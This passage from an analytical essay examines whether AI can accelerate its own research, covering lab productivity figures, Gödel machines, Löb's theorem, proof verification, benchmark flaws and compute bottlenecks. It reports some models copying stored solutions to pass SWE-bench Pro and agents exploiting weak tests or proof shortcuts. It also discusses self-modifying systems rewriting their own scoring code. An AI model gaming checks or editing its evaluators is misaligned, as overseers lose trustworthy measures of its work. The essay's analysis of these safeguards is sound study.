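| 10 | 63.2% | 20.0% |

The agents lead at first, but their second unit of spending adds less than half as much as the first. By the fifth, they have made almost all the gains they can.

The best plan is to spend money on agents until another dollar spent on them picks no more apples than a dollar spent on people. In this example, that happens after 0.81 units. Someone with a budget of 10 who spends the remaining 9.19 units on people picks 64.5% of the apples, compared with 63.2% for people alone. The agents provide a one-off gain, and afterwards people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. A better agent with a longer reach would add another one-off gain. If new models arrive often enough, these gains could look like smooth growth.

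Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in about a month. Elsewhere in their essay they put it at about a week. The best result in METR's later experiment, 1.5%, corresponds to about 24 hours of human work, or three working days. This lower figure is consistent with Cunningham and Shetty's model, because record 78 already included improvements from other agents, which had already found some of the easier ones.

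METR's curves only partly fit the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 soon stopped improving, as the model predicts, but newer AI systems kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending added a roughly similar amount of progress, so returns diminished sharply but did not hit a fixed ceiling.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model also leaves out two ways agents could help more. Agents can help people work faster, and a human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to find. For example, Muon, a learning rule from a human contributor to the speedrun, brought new settings to tune.

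### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have data on real research projects, but most of it measures how much the companies use AI, which doesn't show how much faster their models improve. The table gives figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), along with Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI* (2026).

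| Company and measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code | Share of the code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
| Anthropic: code per engineer | Lines added per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 8× in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: staff poll | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output relative to having no AI | 4× in March 2026 |
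| Anthropic: training-code test | Speed of a small model's training code after Claude rewrites it, relative to the starting code | About 3× in May 2025, about 52× in April 2026 |
| Anthropic: R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI: agent time | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

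Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold gain its staff estimated. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

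The training-code test comes closest to measuring how much one model helps make another. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times as fast, and eleven months later Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times as fast.

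This is far more than the 1.5% that Claude Opus 4.8 managed in the speedrun, most likely because the speedrun code had already been optimised much further, although the two tests also use different code and different models. By record 78, people had made the speedrun code about 30 times as fast, while a researcher could speed up Anthropic's starting code fourfold in a day. Cunningham and Shetty give an extreme example from a set of optimisation tasks, in which an agent made one program 142 times as fast, mainly by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library. Code that trains frontier models is more like the speedrun's, because skilled engineers have already worked on it for years. The 52-fold result is therefore good evidence that Claude has become better at optimising code, but weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its next model.

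The R&D Automation Index covers a much wider range of work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, but Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

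According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries risk.

Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't measure acceleration. If the work Claude leads had once taken 26% of the total time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up the tasks it collaborates on, or smaller because people still have to supervise.

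Anthropic's assessment of overall progress is much more modest than its figures for code. In the September 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. That can be true even if the staff poll is roughly right. If AI made two thirds of the process four times as fast and left the other third unchanged, the whole process would be twice as fast, and any larger share of unaccelerated work would keep the gain below twofold. Waiting for experiments to finish is likely part of that unaccelerated work, because agents can write an experiment's code faster without making the chips run it faster.

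OpenAI's figures suggest a similar pattern. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The typical researcher there now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day. But the figure of 3.1 days of agent time per day of human work measures how long agents run, so a night spent on a dead end counts in full.

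OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, including only tasks with a clear outcome and grouping them by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the latest six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached its highest level since January 2025, but the company's computing power grew considerably over the same period, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase.

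### Can agents do the research as well as the engineering?

AI agents did most of the research in an Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

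Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models suggested what to do next, and another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

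Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never learns to choose good research problems. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this. In METR's classification of the first 77 records, shallow and moderate ideas together account for about a 21-fold speed-up, out of a total of 31-fold. But many of those records applied work from outside the contest. One contributor made training 30% faster mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. Switching was easy, but other people had to design and build the library first.

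## Can a self-modifying program tell whether a change is correct?

Most self-modifying agents decide which changes to keep by comparing test scores. A change that raises the score may still fail to help on other tasks, or may break something the tests don't cover. A mathematical proof could in principle rule out both problems before the change takes effect.

### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code and whatever its designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function that measures success, such as the expected total reward over the machine's lifetime.

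The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them. It runs a rewrite only if it has proved that, at some time t:

u(switch to the new code at t) > u(keep the current code at t)

where u is expected utility. Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already takes into account every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Any rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one, which Schmidhuber calls global optimality. The rewrite can replace the proof searcher too, because the proof has to cover its effect on all later rewrites.

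This guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can make a harmful change even though its proof is valid. Schmidhuber also doesn't promise that the machine will ever change itself. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore any improvement that it can't prove is an improvement, and in some environments it can't prove this for any change.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because finding proofs takes so long. The machine's searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. In a language with two symbols, a program of 100 symbols gets a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If that program produces the first useful proof, the searcher may need about 10³⁰ steps to find it, or about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, even if the program itself takes only one step.

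Schmidhuber replies that the machine can speed up its own searcher, and that some of the proofs it needs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility. But the machine still has to find its first proof with the slow searcher.

The axioms are an even bigger problem for modern AI. To prove that a new learning rule will produce a better language model, the machine would need to derive this from axioms about human language and the world, which nobody knows how to write. Yampolskiy's survey of the limits on self-improvement, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), also considers this kind of search infeasible in practice.

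### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program, however fast the computer it runs on, can work out for every program and every input whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. An engineer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D is given its own code, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

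Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. One such property is sorting every list correctly. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P and then sorts its input by a reliable method. Q sorts correctly only if P stops, so a perfect checker for sorting programs would also solve the halting problem. Yampolskiy applies the theorem to self-improvement, concluding that no test can determine whether an arbitrary program is highly intelligent.

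Both theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. They allow one that gives the right answer for some programs and "unknown" for the rest. A self-modifying system can discard every change marked "unknown", though it will lose some good changes. It can also write changes that are easy to check. For example, code without recursion always stops if every loop has a fixed number of repetitions and every instruction finishes. Replacing x + x with 2x takes one line of algebra to justify.

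Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem is about infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will meet only a finite number in its lifetime. He is right, but a finite set of inputs can still be far too large to check one by one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

### Can a program trust its successor?

Checking a change is a different problem when the new version will make its own decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. In this literature, an agent trusts its successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

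Suppose agent A wants to build a successor, B. Both use the same axioms, T, and both act only after proving that an action is safe. A tries to prove that B will be safe:

1. By examining B's code, A proves that B acts only if T proves the action safe.
2. To conclude that the action really is safe, A also needs the statement "if T proves the action safe, then it is safe".
3. According to Löb's theorem, published in 1955, T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves S, then S" only if T also proves S.
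4. A can therefore complete step 2 only for actions that T already proves safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. A can't give B general approval, so it would have to prove in advance that each of B's future actions is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs A can't. Adding the statement in step 2 to the axioms for every S doesn't help, because the enlarged system still couldn't prove the corresponding statement about itself for every S unless it could also prove that 0 = 1.

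An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that an agent can prove its successor's axioms consistent only if they are weaker than its own. An agent with ten sets of axioms, each strong enough to prove the next one consistent, could approve nine generations of successors before running out.

The obstacle prevents Schmidhuber's machine from finding some of the proofs it needs, but it doesn't contradict his theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering a change to its own code can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound.

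The same paper suggests one way around this, in which the successor serves only as a theorem-proving assistant and the original agent takes all the actions. This could make finding proofs much faster, but the successor can never take over from the original agent.

Another way is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. Applied to belief, they are that an agent believes everything its logic can prove, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it holds those beliefs. Together with sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions make many standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent for agents that reason about their own reasoning. The paper constructs two logics that avoid the problem and presents them as reasonable models of human-like belief.

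A third approach replaces certainty with probability. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about research on tiling, one researcher says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* analyses an agent that can't perfectly predict which action its future self will judge best. If the prediction error reduces utility by at most 2 units, no change to itself looks more than 2 units better than staying the same. The error isn't amplified, but it has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, in every situation the agent might face, and the analysis doesn't guarantee that it will.

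This obstacle doesn't affect today's self-modifying agents, because they don't use proofs to approve their successors. It does matter to anyone who wants a guarantee that covers all later generations.

Two further objections in Yampolskiy's survey seem weaker. In the procrastination paradox, a system has no reason to make a change today if the change will be just as good tomorrow, so it may put the change off forever. The paradox disappears if waiting has any disadvantage, such as using up a limited lifetime. Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, because a program that can write a successor to solve a problem could already solve it by writing the successor. But if the program takes a year to write a successor that solves such problems in a second, the successor is still an improvement.

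### What verified software costs

Engineers can prove that particular programs are correct. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it.

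The whole project took about 25 person-years, or 300 verified lines per person-year. Repeating the work would take less effort, because only about twelve of those person-years went into verifying the kernel itself. Most of the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

The original proof in *seL4* also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work extended the proofs to the compiled program. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violations of the verified properties since the first proof in 2009. The project accepts a code change only after the proofs have been rechecked. A self-modifying program would have to recheck its proofs after every rewrite, though Yampolskiy suspects that re-proving slightly modified code is easier than starting from scratch.

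Independent testing provides some evidence that this effort reduces errors. The seL4 website cites a study in which researchers tested C compilers on randomly generated programs to find bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. In early 2011, its development version was the only compiler tested in which they could find no wrongly compiled code.

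### AI-written proofs

If AI can write the proofs, verification could take much less work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 12,504 formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. For each one, a model had to write both the program and a proof that the program satisfied the specification. A proof checker then accepted the result or returned error messages, and the model usually had five attempts.

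Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus are programming tools that pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author must write more of the steps. On the easier task of adding a Dafny proof to an existing program, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Some of the tasks differed between the three languages, which could have distorted the comparison. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications of classical algorithms in all three and also found that models did best in Dafny. The strongest models could use extra rounds of feedback to repair complex proofs, while open models soon stopped improving with feedback and gained more from separate attempts.

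These results are impressive, but most of Bursuc's tasks involve a single function, whereas seL4 has thousands of lines that have to work together. People or other programs had also written the specifications in advance.

### When a proof proves too little

A proof shows only that a program satisfies its specification. In Dafny, the requirements for a program's output normally go in an "ensures" clause. Without one, the checker can still confirm that the program stops and doesn't, for example, read past the end of a list, but it has no requirements to check the output against.

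Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat Li and colleagues' 2025 method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. The first row of the table gives the share of all attempts that the checker accepted, and the other rows give shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
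|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Ensures clause refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The example program in the prompt had no ensures clause, which probably explains much of the result. The last row also understates how many proofs were useful, because an ensures clause can state a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate specification. The second row is harder to dismiss, since about nine in ten "verified" programs had no stated result for the checker to verify.

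A specification can also require too little. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Their own system, VCG, writes a specification first and rejects any program whose `ensures` clauses don't refer to it. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust tasks failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% on another. Some of the tests may have been wrong, but weak specifications are a likely cause. On the second set, VCG produced a successful program in 7.8% of attempts, compared with 82% in Bursuc's Dafny tests. The models in those tests started with a finished specification, but the problems and languages also differed.

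Some changes to an AI system are easy to specify. A new kernel, for example, should run faster than the old one and return the same numbers within a stated rounding error. A new learning algorithm is harder to specify because it should make the model more useful, and nobody can define "more useful" precisely enough to prove that a change achieves it. Yampolskiy notes that even comparing two general-purpose programs is difficult if one is better at chess and the other at poker. If an agent writes its own specifications, a system that selects for verified changes will tend to favour loose specifications, because they are easier to satisfy.

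### Lucky winners

For most changes, a self-modifying program can only check correctness by testing. But test scores vary by chance, so a program that picks the highest-scoring version is selecting partly for luck.

Suppose an agent writes 20 new versions of itself, all exactly as good as the original. Each version attempts 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of success on each. Its score has a standard deviation of

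√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 59%. It will look 9 points better than the original without being better at all. If the agent tests another 20 versions in each of ten rounds, the best score on record will reach about 64%.

This is close to the worst case. If a version always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its score doesn't vary. Real tasks lie between these extremes. Adding tasks also reduces the effect of luck, but slowly, because halving it takes four times as many tasks.

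Small improvements are therefore expensive to confirm. At a success rate near 50%, each version would need to attempt about 5,000 tasks to distinguish a 2-point gain from no gain with a margin of two standard errors. At about 12 cents a test, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, those 10,000 tests would cost about $1,200.

Selection can inflate scores through luck, but also because agents can adapt to the particular tasks used to select them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents seem to have done on SWE-bench Pro.

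### Faults that accumulate

A change can also raise a score honestly and still introduce a fault that the tests don't reveal. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, the chance that 100 changes contain at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If each change independently has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault after 300 changes is 95%. To keep the risk below 5% over 100 changes, each change could have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of introducing a fault.

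Yampolskiy compares these faults to mutations. Faults that do no immediate harm are the hardest to detect, so they can build up over generations until the program breaks down. A fault in the code that evaluates new versions is especially dangerous, because it makes the system more likely to accept other faults.

Ordinary software also contains many hidden faults, but it mostly works because people keep finding and fixing them. If the system removes 2% of its remaining faults with each new change, the average number of hidden faults levels off at one half instead of growing without limit. Whether a self-modifying program deteriorates therefore depends on both how quickly it finds old faults and how often it adds new ones.

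### A benchmark with broken tasks

These calculations assume that the tests are correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning models could have seen its tasks or solutions in training. The best models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

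OpenAI began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

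Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions leave out requirements or point to the wrong behaviour, so a good solution can fail. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers identified this lack of checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Subtracting 9.4% from 34.1% leaves about a quarter of the tasks with faults that could make good solutions fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, gives a similar figure of 15% to 24%. It describes tests that require the exact class names the original programmers chose. An agent that followed every description perfectly but never guessed such details might therefore score only 75% to 85%, a range the best models have already reached.

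Flawed tests are a serious problem for agents that use the benchmark to choose changes to themselves, because selection will favour agents that guess what the tests require and won't penalise incomplete work when the tests check too little. The version of ELITE that scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro failed only five of its 60 tasks. If those 60 were typical, the tests for between 9 and 15 could reject good solutions. The agent may have become good at guessing what the tests require, or the sample may have contained fewer broken tasks than is typical.

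Systems can also raise their scores without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, so Bursuc and colleagues had to check for tricks such as Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author leave out a proof.

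### Held-out tests, rollback and review

The simplest protection is to retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to select it. In the example with 20 equal versions, the winner's expected score on 100 new tasks falls back to 50%. But if the system then uses the new tasks to choose between versions, the original bias returns, so it needs a steady supply of new tasks or has to use the held-out ones rarely. Keeping the tasks secret also matters. Bursuc and colleagues hid their unit tests from the models because a model that can see the tests can easily write a program that passes them and does nothing else correctly.

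Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a change turns out badly. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on a rollback method called the success-story algorithm. It regularly checks whether the learner has earned reward faster since each change than before it, and undoes the changes that fail. The algorithm can catch harm that appears only after a long delay, but it can't prove that a surviving change caused the improvement.

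If the system has saved all its versions, it can also quickly find which change caused a fault. It tests the middle version to see which half of the changes contains the faulty one, then tests the middle of that half, and so on. With 100 changes, this takes at most seven tests, provided the fault shows up reliably. Restoring an earlier version can't undo what the program has already done in the outside world, such as sending a message or deleting someone else's data.

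Independent review can catch faults that the tests miss. If a reviewer catches 80% of the hidden faults in the earlier example, the chance of at least one surviving 100 changes falls from 63% to 18%. A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remainder cuts the chance to 4%. If both reviewers miss the same faults, as copies of one AI model are likely to, the second adds nothing. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers identified more than twice as many tasks with inadequate tests as the AI agents did.

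Tests, rollback and review are unreliable if the system can edit the code that carries them out. Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite even its proof searcher, but only after the old searcher proves that the change is beneficial. A system that relies on testing lacks this protection, because a change that makes the scoring more generous will itself receive a higher score. Keeping the scoring code and the saved versions where the system can't modify them is safer. People then have to improve the checks, and the system can't safely change faster than those checks allow.

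## Do software gains compound or run out?

If AI systems took over all the research that improves their software, including checking the results, progress would speed up at first because far more researchers would be at work. Whether it kept speeding up on the same chips would depend on how quickly the remaining improvements became harder to find.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency A therefore grows as a power of cumulative effort E:

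A = E^r

For A to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling its efficiency also doubles the amount of research it does each month. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.71 if r is 2, and 1.35 if r is 0.7. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

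| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| **Total** | **16.9** | **30.0** | **59.3** |

With r = 2, all the later doublings together would take less than four more months, so, as with Solomonoff's infinity, the formula must stop working at some point. In the form used earlier, where A improves at a rate proportional to A^ε, ε equals 2 − 1/r, so growth accelerates if r is above 1. A parallelisation penalty moves both ratios closer to 1 but doesn't change that threshold.

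The formula also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways better software helps. AI can do a larger share of research tasks (capability), or do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of research. The paper finds that returns from efficiency are lower than returns from capability in 80% of its simulated cases.

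### How large are the returns?

If progress has been steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Their figure for research effort reflects staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

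An r of 1 is on the threshold, so a change in either figure can reverse the conclusion. For example, r rises to 2.1 if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and falls to 0.5 if research effort grows tenfold and efficiency threefold.

Ho notes in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. He argues that many of them rely on an old figure of threefold growth in efficiency, and that using his own best guess of tenfold should raise them "several-fold". The increase is closer to twofold, because r depends on the logarithm of the growth factor. Ho also suspects that progress sped up when post-training became important. If so, combining his newer figure with older data on research effort would overstate r.

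The estimates aren't independent either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that it and Forethought's earlier analysis both draw heavily on a single 2024 source. A more basic problem is that companies increased staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

### When experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If ten thousand researchers share the chips that a hundred people used before, they can design better experiments but can't run many more.

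Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem with a formula that economists use for production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either limits progress, however much there is of the other.

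With equal weights, fixed compute and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. At this value of ρ, progress could never be more than 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers there were. The table shows the speed-up for other values of ρ.

| ρ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
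|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |

A ceiling on speed eventually turns acceleration into a slowdown. Near the ceiling, research effort per month stops growing, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, which is 1.41 times as long even with r = 2.

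Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4. Forethought gives several reasons to expect less of a bottleneck in AI research. Most of the economic studies compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. The median guess among eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. Long-run estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

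Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Both inputs then grow, which raises the ceiling. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that a company with fixed compute can run only a fixed number of those. Forethought answers that software progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

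Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. This elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 when ρ is negative. When they counted total research compute, they got 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, they got −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but a true value near zero would fit the data and mean that researchers can hardly replace large experiments.

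Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, and the data were weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, for example, that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same at every company in every year. Their results still show that the dispute depends mostly on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and says the exact value matters little in the early stages. That understates the difference, because with a thousand times as much labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of a similar event at about 15%.

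### Better data and larger models

Fixed compute also limits how large a model researchers can train with their new methods. To show why this matters, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Tenfold progress a year implies that training became about a million times as efficient in that time, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

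One explanation is better data. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data and reinforcement learning environments. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little.

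The other explanation is that some methods help large models far more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending both trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and data. A developer who made only these two changes and then kept buying chips would therefore appear to make rapid software progress every year.

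Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean for self-improvement. Suppose capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to a million leaves C at 10,000, because the developer lacks the compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Estimates of r that attribute the whole historical gain to research would then be far too high.

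Real algorithms probably aren't this dependent on scale. Gundlach's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university researchers already do. Gains from better data might not require larger runs either. Filtering data looks like a one-off gain, but AI systems may be able to keep building new practice environments.

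After his review, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, though he doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. That seems reasonable. His higher estimate of software progress raises r, but if much of that progress came from larger training runs, it is weak evidence of what research could achieve without them.

### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues don't try to choose the right formula for combining people, AI and chips. They follow a small improvement around the loop and work out whether it comes back larger. This depends on three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Growth accelerates if

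returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and treat each extra point as an equal proportional gain. The third elasticity is then about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This figure comes from the effect of training compute on the index, so it assumes that better software helps as much as more compute. With returns to research of 1, the condition becomes

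1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x must be above 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain per point looks smaller than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

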